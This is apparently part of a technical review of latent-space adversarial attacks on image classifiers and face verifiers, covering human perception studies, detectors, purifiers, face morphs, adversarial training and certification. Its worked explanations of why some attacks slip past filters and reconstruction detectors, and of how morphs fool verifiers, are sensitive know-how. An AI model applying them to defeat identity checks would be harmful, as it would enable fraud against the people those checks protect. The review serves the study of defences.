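An attack that nobody could notice would score 91.5%, the same as the untouched photographs, so that is a better benchmark than the 50% chance level Shaar and colleagues give. By that standard, people noticed DiffAttack fairly often too. Latent Transfer Attack, which fooled far more classifiers, was about as conspicuous as the pixel attacks. The group treats the study as a rough indication because it had so few participants.

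Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER as a standard protocol for such studies. Participants first take a colour-vision test and then must pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who pass go on to rate 106 images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty are real photographs, 50 come from the attack under study, and six are attention checks. A study takes about 18 minutes per person and costs about £215 in total.

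The analysis compares the average rating of real images, $\mu_{\text{real}}$, with that of adversarial ones, $\mu_{\text{modified}}$. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable, because a study with very few participants would find no significant difference even for an obvious attack. SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption,

$$H_0:\ |\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{modified}}|>0.2,$$

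and calls an attack imperceptible only if the data rule this out. The limit of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments, where the group simulated smaller studies and looked at how much the average rating of real images varied between them.

Fazlija and colleagues applied the protocol to six attacks, with 346 participants and 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Three attacks change only colours. SemAdv (unrelated to SemanticAdv) shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool recolour parts of it. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP samples images that balance resemblance to the original against misclassification. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

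| Attack | Participants | Attack success (%) | Rating, adversarial | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the test, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the limit. In 2018, Song's group expected generated adversarial examples to become less noticeable than pixel attacks as generators improved. SCOOTER includes no pixel attack, so it can't test that prediction, but it shows that a modern generator isn't enough to hide a change. SemAdv's crude hue shift produced a smaller gap than DiffAttack did.

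The diffusion attacks alter images in different ways. DiffAttack tends to make textures unnaturally smooth and to damage written text. AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, while ACA produces a nearly new picture in which the main object looks rather abstract. In the AdvPP and ACA studies, participants also gave real photographs lower ratings and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Fazlija and colleagues infer from this that these attacks made people less sure of what they were seeing.

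AdvPP's lead may be partly due to which photographs it succeeded on. It fooled the target model on only about 240 photographs, and participants saw only the successes. Those may be the photographs that needed the least change. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which all the attacks succeed.

DiffAttack did much worse with SCOOTER's participants than with Shaar's eight. The most likely reason is that SCOOTER's target model was robust, so the attack had to make larger changes. SCOOTER's participants had also just practised spotting altered pictures.

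None of the diffusion studies includes photographs that went through the generator without an attack. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone loses some detail, so people may be noticing the reconstruction rather than the attack. SCOOTER also doesn't have participants identify what an image shows, so its ratings don't test whether the original label still applies. This omission matters most for a method like ACA that redraws the picture.

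### Software in place of human raters

Human studies are slow, so Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $5. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 89 to 95% of the images from the colour attacks and 88.7% of DiffAttack's, but to only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified, while people rated them as more likely modified. A model like this can reject conspicuous attacks cheaply, but a positive rating from it isn't good evidence that an image would fool people. Newer models may do better.

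Automatic quality measures did worse still. Natural Color Fool came first on a combined score from eight of them, although people found it the easiest attack to spot. Fazlija and colleagues single out its low Fréchet distance, a measure of the same kind as FID. But small samples inflate Fréchet distances, and the number of images per attack ranged from about 240 for AdvPP, which has the highest distance, to over 2,700 for Natural Color Fool, which has the lowest. The ranking may therefore reflect sample size more than realism.

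Measures that compare each image with its original avoid this problem, but the 15 that the group tried still predicted human ratings poorly. The most consistent was TOPIQ, whose rank correlation with the ratings was rarely above 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. This is a reason for caution about LPIPS and SSIM, which many latent-search papers use in place of human raters. They can show which of two images is numerically closer to the original, but a small difference in score may mean nothing to a viewer.

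### Filters and purification

A system can also try to remove an attack without first checking for one. Qiu and colleagues tested three simple filters on SemanticAdv and Carlini-Wagner images. Feature squeezing reduced each colour channel from 256 brightness levels to 16, blurring averaged each pixel with its neighbours, and JPEG compression discarded fine detail. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, both attacks still often succeeded after filtering. At one in 10,000, SemanticAdv did slightly better than Carlini-Wagner.

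These filters target noise that varies from one pixel to the next. Along one row, the blur that Qiu and colleagues used gives a pixel a weight of about 0.45 and each of its two neighbours about 0.27. Suppose an attack adds stripes one pixel wide, alternating between +1 and −1. A pixel at +1 becomes

$$0.45\times1+0.27\times(-1)+0.27\times(-1)\approx-0.1,$$

so the blur removes about nine tenths of the change. If the stripes are ten pixels wide, most pixels have neighbours with the same value and don't change at all. Only the edges soften. A much stronger blur would remove the wide stripes, but it would also remove the eyes and mouth that a verifier needs.

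Shaar and colleagues tested three purifiers, which are more elaborate filters that use a neural network to restore the image. HGD trains a denoiser to bring a classifier's internal features back to their values for the clean image. NRP learns a similar correction without labels. DiffPure adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attack as well. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for images made against ResNet-50 and includes four of the study's six pixel attacks.

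| Attack | No purifier, nine classifiers | NRP | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 52.2 | 37.7 | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| P2FA | 83.4 | 52.8 | 67.5 | 21.9 |
| BFA | 82.7 | 57.7 | 77.4 | 26.9 |
| ILPD | 74.4 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 29.4 |
| DiffAttack | 51.1 | 47.0 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9 | 77.3 | 91.3 | 63.9 |

Latent Transfer Attack had the highest success rate under every purifier, also with the other two surrogates. With VGG-16, it still succeeded 88.1% of the time under DiffPure, compared with 41.4% for DiffAttack and at most 24.6% for the pixel attacks.

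Part of that lead existed before purification. The NRP figures allow a fairer comparison because they are also averages over several classifiers, apparently the same nine. Latent Transfer Attack kept 86% of its success rate under NRP and DiffAttack kept 92%, while the six pixel attacks kept 62 to 72%. So both attacks that search a diffusion model's latent space resisted purification better than the pixel attacks, and DiffAttack resisted it at least as well as Latent Transfer Attack, the stronger of the two.

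Shaar and colleagues say this happens because Latent Transfer Attack concentrates its changes in broad patterns more than any other attack they tested. They argue that such changes follow the content of the picture and are hard to separate from it. The broad patterns fit the design of the autoencoder, whose code has one location for every block of 8 by 8 pixels.

A change spread over many pixels survives DiffPure's noise better than a change of the same size to one pixel. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each pixel. If an attack brightens a single pixel by 0.03, the change is lost in the noise. If it brightens a whole block of 16 by 16 pixels by 0.03, the average noise over the block has a standard deviation of only $0.1/16\approx0.006$. The block's average brightness is then almost five standard deviations above its original level, so the diffusion model is likely to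 treat the brighter block as part of the scene and keep it while redrawing the fine detail.

The size of the changes could also explain some of the result, since Latent Transfer Attack alters images more than the pixel attacks do. But visibility and resistance to purification are evidently separate properties. DiffAttack's changes survived NRP best, although they were the least visible to the eight participants. Latent Transfer Attack got through the purifiers more often than any other attack, yet people judged 81% of its images to be modified.

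### A detector based on attributes

Qiu and colleagues also tested AMI, a detector of adversarial faces. It finds the neurons in a face recogniser that respond to named features, such as the eyes or nose, then builds a second version of the network that relies more on them. If the two versions identify a face differently, AMI flags it. The method is based on the idea that both versions give the same result for an ordinary face, while an attack usually works through neurons with no clear meaning.

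The AMI detector did no better than chance against SemanticAdv, which edits named attributes, or Carlini-Wagner, which adds pixel noise. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary faces, it caught 8% of the SemanticAdv images and 12% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. Flagging faces at random at the same rate would catch about 10% of each. The four-point difference is too small to show that semantic edits are harder to detect than pixel noise.

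The setting was difficult for AMI, because the images came from attacks on a ResNet while AMI used another recogniser, VGG-Face. Qiu and colleagues kept only images that VGG-Face placed far from the original photograph, so the attack had some effect on that network too. AMI might do better against images made to attack its own recogniser.

A detector with these error rates would be of little use in practice. If 1,000 of a million faces were SemanticAdv images, it would catch about 80 of them and raise nearly 100,000 false alarms.

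### Traces of the generator

Synthetic-image detectors look for marks that a generator leaves in its output, not for signs of the attack. Some of these marks are too fine for people to notice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Synthetic Image Detection through Diffusion Timestep Ensembling*, found that natural and synthetic images differ in the high frequencies (the fine detail) of their Fourier spectra after a diffusion model has gradually added noise to them. Their detector adds different amounts of noise to an image and combines the outputs of several classifiers trained on noised images.

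Other detectors reconstruct an image with a generative model and measure how much the image changes. A photograph contains detail that the model can't reproduce, so it should change more than an image the model generated.

Suppose a simple decoder can only produce pairs of equal pixels, and its encoder stores the average of each pair. A row of a photograph with the values $(3,5,8,2)$ comes back as $(4,4,5,5)$, with an average error of 2. If $(4,4,5,5)$ goes through again, it comes back unchanged, which identifies it as the decoder's output.

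Searching through the code doesn't remove this trace. If an attack changes the second average from 5 to 6, the decoder produces $(4,4,6,6)$, which also comes back unchanged. The same should hold approximately for Latent Transfer Attack, whose images come straight from Stable Diffusion's decoder, and for every image decoded along an interpolation path. An image can therefore look realistic to people and still carry the trace.

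The LGC attack should behave differently because it adds the difference between two decoded images to the original photograph. In the example, it gives $(3,5,8,2)+(4,4,6,6)-(4,4,5,5)=(3,5,9,3)$. Reconstructing this gives $(4,4,6,6)$, with an average error of 2, the same as for the photograph. A reconstruction detector would therefore have no basis for flagging it, even though a generator shaped the change.

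Even a perfect synthetic-image detector can't identify which images are adversarial. It would flag a photograph passed through the autoencoder for a harmless edit, and it would miss a pixel attack on a real photograph. It is most useful where any generated image is unwelcome, as in an identity check.

Recent results also suggest that reconstruction detectors are fragile. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three of them on images from four diffusion models, with 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic images for each. The detectors worked reliably on unaltered images, but small pixel perturbations aimed at them reduced their accuracy to nearly zero, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that detectors without a trained classifier are vulnerable too.

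These results come from perturbations aimed at a detector, whereas latent search usually targets only a classifier or verifier, so they don't indicate how often a detector would recognise the images that a latent search produces.

### Face morphs

A face morph blends two people's faces so that a verifier accepts the result as either of them. If it ends up in an identity document, both people may be able to use the document. Several recent methods make morphs by interpolating inside a generative model. *StableMorph* (2025) describes MorDiff, which uses a diffusion autoencoder, and LADIMO, which combines the two people's face embeddings and uses a latent diffusion model to turn the result into a face.

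A blend can match both people because its embedding can be close to both of theirs. Suppose two strangers' embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, which puts them 1.41 apart. An embedding of length 1 halfway between them is about 0.77 from each. The 101-layer softmax verifier in Qiu's tests would accept such a morph as both people at its looser threshold of 1.244, but as neither at its stricter threshold of 0.597. A real morph's embedding may not be exactly halfway, so it could match one person better than the other.

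Face morphs don't quite fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires the altered input to keep its correct label, because a morph of two people has no single correct identity. A verifier that accepts the morph as both people is still wrong, since one face can't belong to two people.

Morph detectors are either single-image or differential. A single-image detector has only the suspect picture, so it has to rely on artefacts or traces of the generator. A differential detector also has a trusted photograph of the person, taken under controlled conditions, so it can check the document photograph for features that don't belong to that person. A smoother blend with fewer artefacts should make single-image detection harder, but it should give less protection against a differential detector because the second person's features remain.

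### Does a smoother space make attacks harder to detect?

Most of the relevant measurements are of smooth changes rather than smooth generators. Blurring the change in the latent code improved the similarity scores of Shaar's images, but people still noticed most of the images from the standard attack, which includes the blurring. The group didn't show people images made without the blurring, so how it affects what people notice is unknown.

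The purifier results support the claim that broad changes are harder to filter out than fine ones. They don't show that the blurring helped, because the group didn't compare the purifiers' results with and without it. The changes are broad partly because of the decoder, and the search would presumably favour broad changes even without the blur.

A smoother generator may leave fewer artefacts for people to notice, although StyleGAN's training showed that smoothness and image quality don't always improve together. A short step could also be less likely to turn a 3 into an 8, but the search would then need a longer step to fool the classifier, so the risk of changing the true label may be about the same.

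For synthetic-image detectors, there is a simple reason to doubt the claim. Suppose a generator adds the same faint pattern $p$ to every image. The pattern cancels when one compares two images:

$$\|(g(z)+p)-(g(z')+p)\|=\|g(z)-g(z')\|.$$

The generator's Lipschitz constant is therefore the same with or without the pattern $p$, and a detector given $p$ can find it anywhere on the path. Real traces vary from image to image, but a smooth path doesn't make them fainter.

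The proposed comparison between two latent spaces of the same generator could test the claim directly if the resulting faces were also shown to people and run through detectors. It would need ordinary faces from the same generator as controls, because a detector that flags every face from that generator would otherwise appear to detect the attack.

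## Training and certifying models against these changes

People and detectors miss some adversarial images, so developers also try to make the target model classify them correctly. They can train the model on such images, or try to prove that no change of a certain kind to an image will alter the model's classification.

### Why training on pixel changes isn't enough

Adversarial training puts a search inside the training loop. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the search looks through an allowed set $\mathcal S(x)$ for the image with the highest loss. The training step then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower that loss:

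$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal S(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

In pixel training, $\mathcal S(x)$ contains the images within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8 brightness levels, and an edit adds dark glasses that lower some pixels from 200 to 40. That change of 160 exceeds $\epsilon$, so the search in the training loop could not have produced the edited face.

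Qiu and colleagues tested SemanticAdv on a model trained in this way. They chose 10 people from CelebA, used 80% of their photographs for training and 10% for testing, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to identify the person. Training used 7 PGD steps with a limit of 8 levels per pixel, and the test used 20 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered faces | PGD | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
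| Ordinary | 93.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, on pixel changes | 86.7 | 46.7 | 10.0 |

All these percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images. If that was its size, the adversarially trained model got 14 images right under PGD and 3 under SemanticAdv. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. SemanticAdv also had no pixel limit, and a pixel attack with a limit well above 8 might have caused as many errors. The test shows that the protection doesn't extend far beyond the allowed set, but not that semantic changes are especially hard to resist.

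### Training on generated changes

The obvious remedy is to build the allowed set from a generator. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a conditional VAE on pairs of images, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog. Its decoder $g(z,x)$ takes a photograph and a latent code and returns an altered photograph. The allowed set is

$$\mathcal S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\}.$$

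Here $\epsilon$ limits only the length of the latent code, so the pixels can change a lot. The procedure for each training image is as follows.

1. Start at the centre of the allowed region in latent space.
2. Generate the image and calculate how the classifier's loss changes with the code.
3. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the code is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to that length. With $\epsilon=10$, the code $(9,12)$ has length 15 and becomes $(6,8)$.
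5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then update the classifier's weights to lower its loss on the final image, using the original label.

The generator's weights stay fixed while the classifier trains. Wong and Kolter used seven search steps for CIFAR-10. Training took 22 hours for the generator and 28 hours for the classifier on one graphics card.

The CIFAR-10 generator learned 12 corruptions, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent. "New corruptions" are three types that were not in the generator's training data. The last three columns give accuracy after a 50-step search within latent radii equal to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of real corruptions' latent codes.

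| Training | Unaltered | New corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Pixel changes, $L_2$ | 90.8 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Pixel changes, $L_\infty$ | 89.7 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| The 12 real corruptions | 90.6 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random generated corruptions | 94.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
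| Worst generated corruptions | 94.6 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Pixel training helped considerably at the two smaller radii, even though it never involved fog or snow. Its advantage over ordinary training was much smaller at the largest radius. Other groups built the two pixel-trained models, so differences in design may explain part of the result.

Most of the improvement over training on the 12 real corruptions came from sampling the generator at random. Searching for the worst case added only about 3 points at the middle radius, but 12 at the largest. (The paper's text gives 17.8% for the real corruptions at the middle radius, but according to its table that figure belongs to the largest.)

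The models trained with the generator have an advantage in the last three columns because the same generator produced the test images. The new corruptions are a fairer test. On these, training with the generator still helped, but searching for the worst case was barely better than random sampling.

In a second experiment, Wong and Kolter trained a model to label materials in indoor scenes, using a generator that had learned changes in lighting. Compared with training on real lighting variations, adversarial training raised accuracy under the worst lighting from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered it under ordinary variations from 45.2% to 41.7%.

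### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training on pixel changes usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on images from their layer-wise StyleGAN search made it more accurate on them. They used only images that fooled the model in fewer than ten steps, to leave out unrealistic ones. For a segmentation model, they searched a different generator, which draws a scene from a map of object classes. They also trained classifiers on images from Song's latent search. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each kind of training.

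| Training images | Task | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed's | Scenes | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| | Gender | 95.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| | Segmentation | 67.9 | 69.3 | 2.7 | 60.2 |
| Song's | MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 12.8 | 84.5 |
| | SVHN | 97.8 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 86.4 |
| | CelebA | 98.0 | 96.9 | 16.2 | 85.9 |

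Poursaeed and colleagues say the difference arises because their images stay close to the data manifold, while Song's are less realistic. Wrong labels could be just as important, because training on a wrongly labelled picture teaches the classifier to make a mistake. People rejected the intended label far more often for Song's MNIST images than for Poursaeed's scenes, cars and cats.

The gains on unaltered images are only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives the original scene classifier's accuracy as 87.7%, which is 1.2 points below the 88.9% in the table, a difference twice the reported gain. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on ordinary StyleGAN images, so the gain may come from training on more images rather than from using adversarial ones.

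The results on adversarial images may also overstate the retrained classifiers' robustness. The original classifiers scored 0%, which suggests that the test images came from a search against them. If so, the retrained classifiers were tested only on images transferred from that search, and a new search against the retrained classifiers would probably find more errors.

### Certifying a whole path

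Even if one search finds no adversarial examples for a classifier, a better search may. Certification aims to rule this out by proving that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in a set. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, do this for all the images a generator produces from a line segment in its latent space.

Many networks consist of linear layers and ReLUs, which set negative numbers to zero, and the method relies on this structure. A linear layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the method only has to calculate where the two ends go. A ReLU bends the segment wherever one of its numbers changes sign, so the method splits it there.

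For example, suppose the position $t$ along the segment runs from 0 to 1, and a linear layer turns it into the numbers $(2t-1,\ 1-t)$. The ends become $(-1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first number changes sign at $t=0.5$, so after the ReLU the path has two straight pieces, from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.5)$ and from there to $(1,0)$. Let these numbers be the two pixels $p_1$ and $p_2$ of a tiny image, and let the classifier's margin for the correct class be

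$$s=p_1+p_2-0.4.$$

The margin is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6 at the three corners. It changes linearly along each piece, so it never falls below 0.1, and the classifier is right for every $t$. In a deeper classifier, the same splitting continues through its layers.

Tracking every piece takes too much computation in a large generator, because each layer can split the pieces again. Mirman and colleagues therefore replace groups of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which keeps only each neuron's lowest and highest values. In the example, a box around the first piece has $p_1=0$ and $p_2$ between 0.5 and 1, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the proof works. A box around the second piece also includes $p_1=p_2=0$, which never occurs on the path and gives a margin of −0.4. The method could then prove only that the classifier is right on between 50% and 100% of the segment.

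A certificate can either guarantee that the answer never changes along the segment or give lower and upper limits on the share of the segment with the right answer. The boxes may make these limits too wide, but the true share always lies between them.

Mirman and colleagues tested the method on CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the classifier, which detects 40 attributes, had 24,676. For 100 pairs of faces with matching attributes, the limits were less than 0.2 percentage points apart on average. The calculation took under 30 seconds, whereas exact tracking often ran out of memory.

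Standard certification methods proved nothing useful because they enclose the images in a convex region. Any convex region that contains two faces also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a double exposure that the generator wouldn't produce.

One test blended the codes of a photograph and its mirror image, so that the head appeared to turn. The classifier provably gave the same answer along the whole path for 32 of the 40 attributes. Another test gradually added a moustache, and the answers for 30 attributes provably stayed the same. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. These limits don't show whether the classifier was wrong on the rest, since some people might say that a face with a heavy moustache has a beard.

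This test involved nearly 100,000 neurons, far fewer than the diffusion models in recent searches have. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues later published a version of the verifier called GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

A certificate for one segment also covers only a very small part of a latent space. Attribute-space interpolation follows a single segment, so a certificate could rule out adversarial examples along it if the editor has suitable layers. But that search rarely succeeded in Qiu's experiment, and the certificate would cover almost none of the images that feature-map interpolation can reach.

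*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) extends certification along segments to changes such as rain, artistic style, and opening or closing the eyes. Its framework, GCert, moves an image's latent code in a chosen direction, whereas GenProve interpolates between the original image and a changed one. GCert needs a latent space with independence, meaning that moving in one direction changes only one property of the image. It also needs continuity, meaning that the property changes gradually, so that all the altered images lie on one segment.

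Yuan and colleagues say that certification with such a latent space can be both sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim, and complete, meaning it certifies every true one. Both properties refer to the generated images. If the latent direction for closing the eyes also changes the person's apparent age, the proof is still valid, but it covers the two changes together rather than eye closure alone.

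### How good the generator must be

A guarantee about generated images can be meaningless if the generator is poor. If a generator ignored its latent code and always returned the original photograph, any classifier would pass certification because the image would never change.

Wong and Kolter reply to this objection with two requirements. The first is that the allowed set must contain a close approximation of each real change. For a photograph $x$ and a real altered version $\tilde x$, they require

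$$\min_{\|z\|\le\epsilon} d\big(g(z,x),\tilde x\big)\le\delta,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images and $\delta$ is the permitted error. The generator that always returns the original would fail this test. The second requirement is that real changes must be likely when someone draws codes at random, which matters for training on random samples.

Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE meets both requirements if it is trained well enough. Its loss penalises poor copies of $\tilde x$ and codes far from those the network predicts from $x$ alone. When both penalties are small, some code near the centre of the allowed region must reproduce $\tilde x$ well. They then set the region's radius to the largest distance they find among held-out real pairs, which was 28 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

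The approximation is still fairly rough. The average squared error on the CIFAR-10 corruptions was 0.005 per pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 18 brightness levels, more than twice the limit in Qiu's pixel training. A classifier could therefore classify every generated foggy picture correctly but still misclassify the real one.

The requirements also don't limit what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this and prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small. But an oversized set may include images that no longer fit their labels, and training on those could do harm.

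Relying on pairs restricts the method to changes that someone has recorded. Sven Gowal and colleagues avoid pairs by using a StyleGAN that separates kinds of variation by itself. Wong and Kolter object that this makes it hard to tell what the allowed set will contain.

Wong and Kolter also certify classifiers by randomised smoothing, with the noise added to the latent code instead of the pixels. The classifier votes over many images generated from noisy codes. If at least a share $p$ of the votes would go to the winning class, the answer can't change within a latent radius of

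$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used earlier. With $\sigma=3.19$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is about 4.1. This covers every direction in the latent space, unlike a certificate for one segment, but it depends on sampling and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image.

At this noise level ($\sigma=3.19$), they certified the correct answer for 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9, and for none at 10.2. They suggest that the noise reaches too close to the edge of the allowed region, and give the noise's typical length as about 23. That length would be right for $\sigma=1$, but with about 500 latent numbers and $\sigma=3.19$ it should be about 71, far beyond the allowed region's radius of 28. The votes would then come mostly from images the generator never learned to make.

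*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies the generator's output instead of the classifier's answer. The method generates images from many noisy versions of a latent code and returns one near the centre of the most tightly clustered half of them. When the code moves by a given amount, the returned image changes, with 99% probability, by no more than a calculated perceptual distance.

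They applied it to BigGAN, which generates ImageNet images from a 128-dimensional latent vector, for moves of up to 0.05. That is less than half a percent of the typical length of a standard normal vector of that dimension. The resulting bound on perceptual change resembles a local Lipschitz constant, but protecting a classifier would also require proof that the classifier tolerates that much change.

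### Projecting inputs onto the generator's range

Defense-GAN, a method from 2018, leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. Like the projection that Fawzi and colleagues suggested, it searches for the latent code whose image is closest to the input,

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. A generator usually can't reproduce the fine noise of a pixel attack, so this projection removes much of it.

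Joshi and colleagues ask whether the defence could work against an attack whose images already lie in the generator's range. If the attacker and defender use the same generator, the defence should fail, because a perfect projection returns such an image unchanged.

A defender could use a different generator or allow only typical codes. This might help against Joshi's Fader searches, which could push attributes far beyond their training values. But it would also alter unusual genuine faces, and an attacker could keep the search within typical codes.

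An imperfect projection might also disrupt an attack by accident, or make the classifier's gradients hard to calculate. Poursaeed and colleagues cite Anish Athalye and colleagues, who found that many defences fail because they only hide gradients from the attacker. Hiding gradients does nothing against a black-box search such as Latent-HSJA, which doesn't use them.
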